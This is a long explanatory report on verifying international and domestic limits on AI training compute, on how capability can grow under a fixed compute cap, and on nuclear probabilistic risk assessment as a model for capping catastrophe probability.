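Power readings can also test a claim that chips were idle. If an operator with 100,000 chips reports 7 percent of them as idle, those 7,000 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about four days. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so a meter that hasn't been tampered with would show if the claim were false. An inspector can also supply random data to fill the chips' memory, then demand pieces of it at short notice, which leaves no room in memory for a hidden model.

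Secure chips would themselves produce records that their owners could not alter. Some processors already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to shield software and data from the machine's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry* notes that researchers have repeatedly broken such protections in Intel and AMD processors. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed adding new verification mechanisms to AI chips, with open designs that all parties could examine and enough protection to withstand tampering by a state. If this worked, it would remove much of the need for taps and guards. But the mechanisms would take years to reach most data centres, and rival states might never agree that a chip was free of hidden modifications. The overview therefore recommends equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres, with each side relying only on processors it made itself.

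### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler system that governments could apply to domestic companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outsiders should verify the reports. The system is meant to support "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI progress. A cap on the share of computing power used to improve AI is a kind of conduct ban, and it covers the many experiments that a limit on single training runs would miss.

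*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method in which a company would log every job with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also keep the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it would log the model, the amount of text and whether the output was later used in training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities.

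The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. In one example, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent after a cap, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

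Sorting the jobs is probably the most contestable step. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that the category is hard to define crisply. A test that shows why a model gives dangerous answers may also show how to make it more useful. Executives could persuade themselves that such work counts as safety work, and Dean and Larsen expect some misreporting of this kind without deliberate deception. They have the same concern about research that relies on computers outside the company's own accounts. Privacy protections leave another gap, because some customers pay for a service that keeps no copy of their conversations, and the log for those jobs would have no text to examine.

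Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong incentive to defeat the method. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even with that incentive. Nobody has yet operated such a system, and Larsen and Dean (2026) write on the project's blog that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

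Disclosures with an error of 6 percent could support a cap on research but could not by themselves enforce a low limit on training runs. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent. The cap would still force a large reduction from 64 percent. But for an operator with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, which could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in five days.

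The disclosures also depend on a complete inventory. Lifland divides the inspector's job into checking that the visible computation matches the report and that no other computation is hidden. He argues that almost every pacing rule needs both checks, including rules that do not mention computation, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model internally. Otherwise, a company could break the rule on chips that inspectors do not watch.

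### Assurance and secrecy

States may refuse inspections even when they want the limit enforced. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this as a trade-off. An agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but monitoring can also give a rival information that would help it in a conflict. If the least monitoring one side needs to detect cheating reveals more than the other side can tolerate, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off without an arms race.

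In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to end nuclear testing. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as an opportunity for spying, offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect largely from outside the other's territory. Both countries went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground.

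An inspector checking an AI data centre for violations could also learn secrets belonging to the operator and its customers. Model weights are valuable and easy to copy, and a training method may be worth stealing even if it fits on one page. Customers' records might include military or commercial secrets. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to admit the other's inspectors or equipment to data centres that hold this information.

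Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that an inspector can check a fact without seeing the data that prove it. The chain of hashes and protected computers is meant to keep the data in the building and give the inspector only a short result. Engineers have already built systems like this for nuclear arms control. These systems, including one called CIVET, measure the radiation from a warhead and show the inspector only whether it passed, because the full measurement could reveal the weapon's design.

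Zero-knowledge proofs could make the protected computers unnecessary. Such a proof lets an operator show that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. For example, the operator could commit to a model's weights and later prove that a given answer came from that model, while keeping the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve, and suggests that these proofs could help verify pacing requirements.

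The standard objection to proving a model's answers used to be the amount of computation required. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as generating it. Proving every answer would take far too much computation, but the inspector can again use sampling. If the operator had to prove only one answer in 10,000, chosen by the inspector afterwards, its computation would rise by less than 1 percent. These proofs don't show what the chips did between answers, so the inspector would still need taps or power measurements to rule out hidden training.

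These techniques reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. The protected computers handle weights and customer data, and some of them belong to the inspector. A malicious device could leak information one bit at a time by deliberately causing errors, so the overview proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults. The protected area might need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but its designers have to prevent leaks of even a few bits. Most zero-knowledge systems for AI hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its parts.

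Cryptography also cannot hide the inventory. For sampling to work, the inspector must know how many chips the other side has and where they are, which a military planner would also like to know. A government might accept hashed records from its commercial data centres and still refuse to register the chips that its intelligence agencies use. If an agreement exempted those chips, sampling the others could not show what the exempt ones were used for.

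### What existed by late 2026

By late 2026, engineers had built or tested many of the parts separately, but not the complete chain. Much of the table below is based on the open problems listed in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

| Component | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps in use at stock exchanges and telephone companies | A hashing tap that has survived attacks by experts and that rival states would accept |
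| Power and chip readings | Detection of hidden training in two 2026 studies | Evidence that false alarms would be manageable across thousands of chips |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Demonstration on a model with 4 billion weights | Efficient software for the largest models |
| Exact recomputation of training | Early research | A method ready for large training runs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | FlashProve, a public prototype | Lower costs, and proofs that cover training |
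| Protected computers for inspection | Similar systems for nuclear warheads | A working version for AI records |
| Memory checks | First experiments | A way to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network |
| Shielding against radio and power-line leaks | Expensive enclosures for secret government work | Cheap versions for whole data centres |
| Compute allocation disclosures | A published method | Checks strong enough for a binding cap |

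Parts that work separately may not work together. If a tap lost a small share of its data, for example, the records would have gaps that inspectors could not tell from concealment. The overview calls for teams of experts to try, from the first prototype onward, to run undeclared work on monitored hardware and smuggle out the results. Until such trials are done, any figure for the reliability of the whole chain is a guess.

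*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably begin by shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. The data centres could reopen for permitted work once the tools were ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments might need around a year to set up measures such as recomputing a data centre's output. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that work under those restrictions, if any exist, unless AI systems greatly accelerated the research.

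## How a permitted training run can still be dangerous

Even a perfect inspection of the world's chips could show only that nobody had exceeded the limit. Whether that makes people safer depends on how well computation predicts danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this about the rules their methods would verify. Proof that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a risk test, does not show that the rule addresses the danger.

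A developer who stays under 10^24 FLOP can still make a model more capable through better training methods, training on a stronger model's answers, further training, and more computation at inference. Developers can also appear to stay under this limit by splitting a larger run among many sites.

### Better methods under a fixed limit

Two developers can use the same amount of computation and get very different models, because one has cleaner data or a more efficient algorithm. Researchers measure progress in data and algorithms by how much the computation needed to reach a given ability falls each year. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a run of L operations t years from now will achieve what takes L × r^t operations today.

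A 2024 estimate found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the precise figure as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. If the halving time is eight months, then after two years a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit what once took 8 × 10^24. That is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B needed, so a 10^24 limit that forbade anyone to repeat those runs would allow new models of similar ability in under two years.

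Most later estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six times per year with its main method, and five with a direct check on 12 models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the broadest estimate, which includes training after the main run. Its best guess is ten times per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is the main exception, at about 2.1 times per year.

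| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Halving time | What a 10^24 FLOP limit is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 11 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| The eight-month figure | 2.8 times | 8 months | 8 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 months | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 10^26 |
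| Epoch AI, 80 percent interval | 2 to 50 times | 12 to 2 months | 4 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^27 |

If training efficiency improved tenfold per year, the draft agreement's lower threshold would also become less protective. After two years, an unreported run of just under 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in 18 days, would match a run done today at the prohibition threshold.

These rates are very uncertain, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used and the statistical models are often built on the assumption that every company has equally good methods. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption alone could make one published estimate as much as nine times too fast. Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design used in current language models, cut the computation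 needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

A low limit may erode more slowly than the table suggests, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to such improvements, but that figure is extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP from experiments at or below 10^18.

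Small-scale experiments also show that training is becoming more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training roughly 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times per year. That is well below most of the rates in the table, though companies' secret methods may be better than the public ones.

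Even the slower rates matter for a rule meant to last decades. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year. A fixed limit stops that growth, but if methods also improve tenfold per year, the limit does not affect the larger source of progress.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an unusual record of the company's progress in pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better.

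*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This does not show that a compute threshold now erodes seven times as fast, because a company can lower its loss with larger runs as well as better methods, and a threshold would prevent the larger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly catching up and need not continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI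 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

The record is still evidence against setting a threshold and never revising it. Most of the estimates in the table rely on models from before the acceleration. If better methods caused even half of that acceleration, those estimates are probably too low for 2026.

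### Splitting a run among many sites

Training normally requires fast connections, because the chips must combine their adjustments to the weights every few seconds. For a model with 100 billion weights, sending one full set of adjustments at two bytes per weight would take about a minute over a link of 25 gigabits per second. Sites that exchanged adjustments after every step would spend most of their time waiting. If each site instead trains its own copy of the model for an hour before the sites combine their copies, they spend only about 2 percent of the time waiting, although the resulting model may be somewhat worse.

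Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement lets an owner keep together outside a declared facility, perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in two weeks. If 250 such groups pooled their work, the total would be 2 × 10^24, twice the prohibition threshold, though each group stayed below the reporting threshold of 10^22. The law can and should define this as one run. But each site's records would look lawful on their own, so an inspector would have to discover that the sites were working together.

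*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and one link to the outside that is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to exchange training updates. This would probably also hamper harmless services that move a lot of data, such as video generation. The restriction works only on chips that inspectors have found.

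### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model needs less computation because the stronger one has already done the hard part of the learning. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training computation. At the same ratio, a run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of the ability of a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may be quite different for large models.

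A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model will not usually surpass it, so distillation spreads dangerous abilities more readily than it creates them. This spread still matters if a ban leaves existing models in service, because many of them took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train and any could serve as a teacher. A law could forbid training on these models' answers, but it would also affect small developers who use such answers to build cheap, narrow tools, and inspectors would need to know where each training text came from.

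### Further training after the main run

After pretraining, developers improve a model by other methods, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

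Individual techniques of this kind have usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more pretraining computation would, according to estimates Epoch AI collected. Whether the law counts them depends on its wording. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act counts all computation intended to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

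Counting training compute broadly closes the obvious loophole but doesn't measure what the extra training achieves. A run of 10^23 FLOP may teach a model to write in a company's house style or to break into computers. The draft agreement's separate limit for older models applies equally to both kinds of run.

### More computation at inference

Some gains in capability require no training, because a model can work on a problem for longer or try it many times. If 5 percent of attempts produce a correct solution, and a program can recognise a correct solution, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. Software vulnerabilities are often easy to check with a program, but many scientific ideas are not.

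*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observes that laws on advanced AI are largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to greater ability, while companies have turned to reasoning at inference. In support of this concern, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and identified reasoning models as the cause.

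Scher and colleagues concede that once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They want a halt before anyone trains such a model. A training threshold does not restrict the use of a dangerous model that already exists.

### Translating "no superintelligence"

Public campaigns for a ban often do not mention computation. Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

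An inspector could not enforce those words. Nobody can reliably predict before a training run whether the resulting system will qualify. By the time it can be tested, any breach has already happened, and no finite set of tests covers all cognitive tasks. The word "developing" also makes compliance depend on purpose, since the same experiment might be a step towards superintelligence or towards better translation software. The law has to be written in terms of something easier to observe.

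Computation is the most visible substitute. A limit on it misses the dangers described earlier in this section, and it also forbids some harmless work, such as training a very large model that only forecasts the weather. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. The weather model's developer would then have some paperwork to do but could still build the model. The draft agreement tries to avoid banning harmless work by exempting specific applications, such as self-driving cars, but then someone must check that an exempt model is narrow.

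Pretraining loss is a newer candidate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's idea that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies couldn't evade a limit on loss by improving their pretraining methods, as they could with a limit on computation. But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on that stage, which has its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz notes that loss also varies with the training data and with how a model divides text into pieces, so an inspector would struggle to compare companies.

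A ban could instead use a capability threshold, based on what tests show a model can do. This measures the danger more directly, and it covers a dangerous model however little computation its developer used. But developers must do at least some of the training before a model can be tested. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but an inspector who relies on the test would be surprised either way. A model can also pass the test and then acquire the forbidden ability through further training.

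Tests can also flag harmless models as dangerous. Developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them much better at real work, so a high score may overstate what a model can do. A test of biological knowledge may flag a model built for vaccine research.

### A ban on research

The draft agreement also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise make ever smaller groups of chips dangerous. They warn that even ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous.

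Research into algorithms can start with one chip, which weakens the claim that bans are easy to verify, because that claim assumes that developers need thousands of conspicuous chips. A single H100 could complete each of the largest experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^18 FLOP, in about 40 minutes. Patel and Han's largest runs would take seven hours each on one H100, and a legal, undeclared group of 16 could complete more than 50 of them a day. Satellite images, power records and chip registers would reveal nothing unusual.

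Researchers need some larger tests because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Limits on training runs therefore slow this research even if they can't expose it. The draft also has inspectors check that approved medium-sized runs use only methods from a permitted list. If a developer used an unfamiliar method in a run that inspectors could see, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

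Otherwise, governments have to verify compliance by monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But interviewers cannot confirm that someone has not had an idea. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about any given project, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

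Wording a ban is also difficult. A ban on better algorithms would miss most of the improvement that Patel and Han measured, which came from data. Much of the work of improving data is collecting and filtering web pages, which search engines also do. A ban that covered this work would forbid a lot of ordinary software engineering, and a ban on making training more efficient would also stop work that reduces the electricity used by medical or scientific models.

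### The replies and their costs

One response to erosion is to lower the threshold over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^23 over two years to keep the permitted level of ability constant. At Epoch AI's best guess of the rate, it would have to fall to 10^22. A university group with 16 H100s could reach that lower figure, yet compute thresholds are often defended partly because they spare universities and small companies. A falling limit would also make secret runs even harder to find by random inspection.

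Governments could instead start with a wide margin. If dangerous abilities would take 10^26 FLOP with present methods (an arbitrary figure, since nobody knows the true one), a limit of 10^24 would be 100 times lower. Better methods would use up that margin in about four and a half years if they halve the compute needed every eight months, but in only two years if they cut it tenfold annually. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit for this reason, and accept that the world would forgo beneficial AI. The limit would burden developers who want to build new models no more capable than ones already in public use.

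In response, the draft would restrict chips, training runs and research together. If the research ban works, methods improve more slowly and the margin lasts longer. This is the most convincing of the replies, but it makes the whole agreement depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part for inspectors to check and affects the most people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor training, though they think an uncontrolled race poses a greater authoritarian risk. Adding controls on inference would extend the monitoring from the few organisations that train large models to hospitals, schools and anyone else who uses one.

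## How a reactor's accident probability is calculated

A cap on the probability of catastrophe would apply no matter how little computation a developer used, but someone would have to calculate that probability. Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem for fifty years. Accidents that melt a reactor's core are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency by counting them, so they calculate it from the failures that would have to happen first, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, the calculated number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that severely damage the fuel.

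### Event trees and fault trees

The analysis starts with a list of initiating events, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of grid power, and a frequency for each. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the outcome usually depends on whether anything is still cooling it.

An event tree traces what can happen after an initiating event. It branches at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. The analyst calculates the frequency of each path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path, then adds up the frequencies of the paths that end in core damage.

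A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and supplies the probabilities for the event tree's branches. It joins causes with "or" where any one is enough to produce the failure, and with "and" where all are necessary. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of two open valves in parallel. The flow stops only if both close, so the tree joins their failures with "and".

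Suppose a cooling system has one pump and one valve. Out of every 1,000 times the plant needs the system, the pump fails to start five times, the valve sticks twice, a maintenance crew has left the valve closed twice, and the electricity supply fails once. Any one of these faults stops the water, so the system fails about ten times in 1,000, or once in 100.

Analysts estimate the failure probabilities of pumps and valves from records of tests and repairs. If a pump is tested every month and fails about once in 17 years, one plant will see too few failures to estimate its failure probability reliably. A hundred similar pumps would fail about six times a year in total, so analysts pool records from many plants and often from other industries. Where there are few records, they rely on engineers' judgement. They should also give each estimate an uncertainty range and carry these ranges through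 to the final result.

Human error is harder to quantify. Staff can start an accident, disable equipment without noticing, or make a bad situation worse, and they sometimes have only a few minutes to act. They can also rescue a plant by improvising in ways that don't appear in any procedure or failure record. Lewis and colleagues thought analysts had probably underrated this possibility, but had no numbers to support that view.

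### Two safety systems

Suppose the initiating event happens once in ten years, and the plant has two of these cooling systems, either of which is enough to protect the core. If they fail independently, the frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10^-5 per year, which is once in 100,000 years.

But suppose both systems draw on the same electricity supply. One of the ten failures in 1,000 now disables both, and the other nine remain independent. The frequency becomes

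0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-4

This is about eleven times the first answer. Each system still fails once in 100 demands, so testing them separately would give the same results in both cases.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also limits how much safer a plant can become by adding equipment, as the table shows for shared failures that disable every system at once.

| Share of failures that disable all systems | Core damage with two systems | Core damage with three systems |
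|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 20% | 1 in 4,800 years | 1 in 5,000 years |

A careful analyst would notice the shared electricity supply, because it appears in both fault trees. Other shared causes do not appear on any drawing. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among them. Analysts have to estimate from few past cases how often such causes disable several parts together.

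An omitted sequence can make the estimate just as wrong. Suppose a fire breaks out near the cables once in 1,000 years, one such fire in five disables both cooling systems, and the analyst left this sequence out. Including it would add 2 × 10^-4 per year and nearly triple the total. If the pump fails to start six times in 1,000 instead of five, the total rises by only 2 percent. An auditor could check every multiplication in the analysis without discovering that the fire was missing.

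### From core damage to public harm

A full PRA has three levels. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency. Level 2 estimates how likely radioactive material is to escape from the containment (the strong building around the reactor), how much would escape, and how soon. If one core-damage accident in ten led to a large release, the plant in the example would have a large release about once in 90,000 years.

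Level 3 estimates the harm to people and property, which depends on the wind, the number of people nearby, how quickly they leave and how radiation affects them. The medical assumptions alone can change the estimate severalfold. According to Lewis and colleagues, the predicted number of early deaths roughly triples if people exposed to high doses are assumed to receive only minimal treatment instead of careful supportive care. The cancer estimate depends on whether radiation adds a fixed number of cases or multiplies the existing rate. If it multiplied the rate of every cancer for the rest of people's lives, the predicted number of cases would be four times as high.

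A law that capped the chance of mass death would therefore need a Level 3 result, which includes the uncertainties of all three levels. A cap on the chance of core damage would be easier to audit, but core damage is less directly related to public harm.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Early American regulators assumed severe conditions and required reactor designs that could cope with them, without calculating the probability of an accident. A 1957 government study, WASH-740, estimated an upper limit on the harm from a large accident, but experts then thought it impossible to estimate how likely one was. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits the British engineer F.R. Farmer with an early alternative, his 1967 suggestion to judge reactors by how often accidents of each size would occur.

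In 1972 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, recruited MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the plan Rasmussen put to the commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer. Rasmussen proposed to combine fault trees, more powerful computers and the growing record of plant operation, and Hanauer was persuaded, though troubled.

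The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail, including one at Peach Bottom, and extended the results to about 100. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way.

The study found practical problems that the older approach had missed. At one of the two reactors, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a check valve, which is meant to let water flow in only one direction. Engineers soon dealt with the problem at the plants it affected. The study also concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed a good deal to the risk.

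But the NRC publicised the study mainly as proof that reactors were safe. According to its press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. After critics attacked the calculations and a congressional committee chairman expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included critics and defenders of the study.

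### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They accepted event trees and fault trees, the use of non-nuclear failure data, and expert judgement where the experts had relevant experience. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty.

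One of Lewis and colleagues' main examples concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so the probability would be 10^-12 if the failures were independent, and 10^-6 if one failure in 100 affected all the rods. The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 10^-9. An ordinary average gives 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times as high. They wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended giving a range whenever the evidence could not support a single number.

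They thought that NRC staff had since done better by starting from an actual failure. A test at a German reactor had found the whole emergency shutdown system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years, which gives a rate of about 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 6 × 10^-5. This was four to five times the study's estimate.

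The review also examined the study's treatment of a fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, in March 1975. The fire disabled several systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators lost the last four of the eleven valves that kept the pressure low, and the only pump still supplying water was too small to do so for long. Workers repaired the valves in time. To estimate how easily things could have gone worse, Rasmussen's team treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, with an average of five and a half hours. A standard formula then gave a 63 percent chance that they would fail earlier than they did. The formula did not describe what had happened, because the valves had stopped when their shared tank of compressed air ran out after frequent use.

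Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error contributed as little to the risk of accidents as the study claimed. Some of them thought that an accident sequence missing from the study would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. At the time, reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt.

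The study was also very hard to check. It was nearly a foot thick, and readers struggled to follow any calculation from beginning to end or to tell which numbers were measurements and which were opinions. Its summary understated both the uncertainty and the possible consequences of an accident.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study's figures to compare designs or rank accident sequences. Comparisons are more reliable because an error that doubles the estimates for two designs does not change which one looks better. The same error could change whether a design appears to meet a probability cap, because a cap applies to the absolute figure.

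The nuclear industry was more confident in the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the findings of the industry's research institute, argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk and could have understated it by at most a factor of four. Inside the NRC, the Lewis Committee's review made staff wary of PRA. Tom Murley, who later ran the agency's reactor regulation office, recalled in an NRC history that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

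That changed in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA, according to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995).

### Several teams, one system

If a probability has legal force, different analysts should get similar answers for the same plant. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, tested whether they did by giving the same problems to separate teams. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) describes four exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and whole accident sequences.

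In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). They had to identify shared causes of failure, model them and quantify them. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human-reliability exercise (Poucet, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, 1988). The organisers wanted to measure how uncertain such analyses were and eventually to agree on common procedures.

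In the two-system example, teams with the same failure records can reach different results. If one team assumes that 2 percent of failures are shared and another assumes 20 percent, their core damage frequencies differ by a factor of seven. Data from a different plant can also mislead. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a participant's report, warns of two kinds of error that make results extremely pessimistic when analysts apply data to a system with a different number of backups. For instance, an analyst might find that a tenth of failures in two-pump systems stop both pumps and assume that a tenth of failures in a four-pump system stop all four, although many shared failures would stop only two or three.

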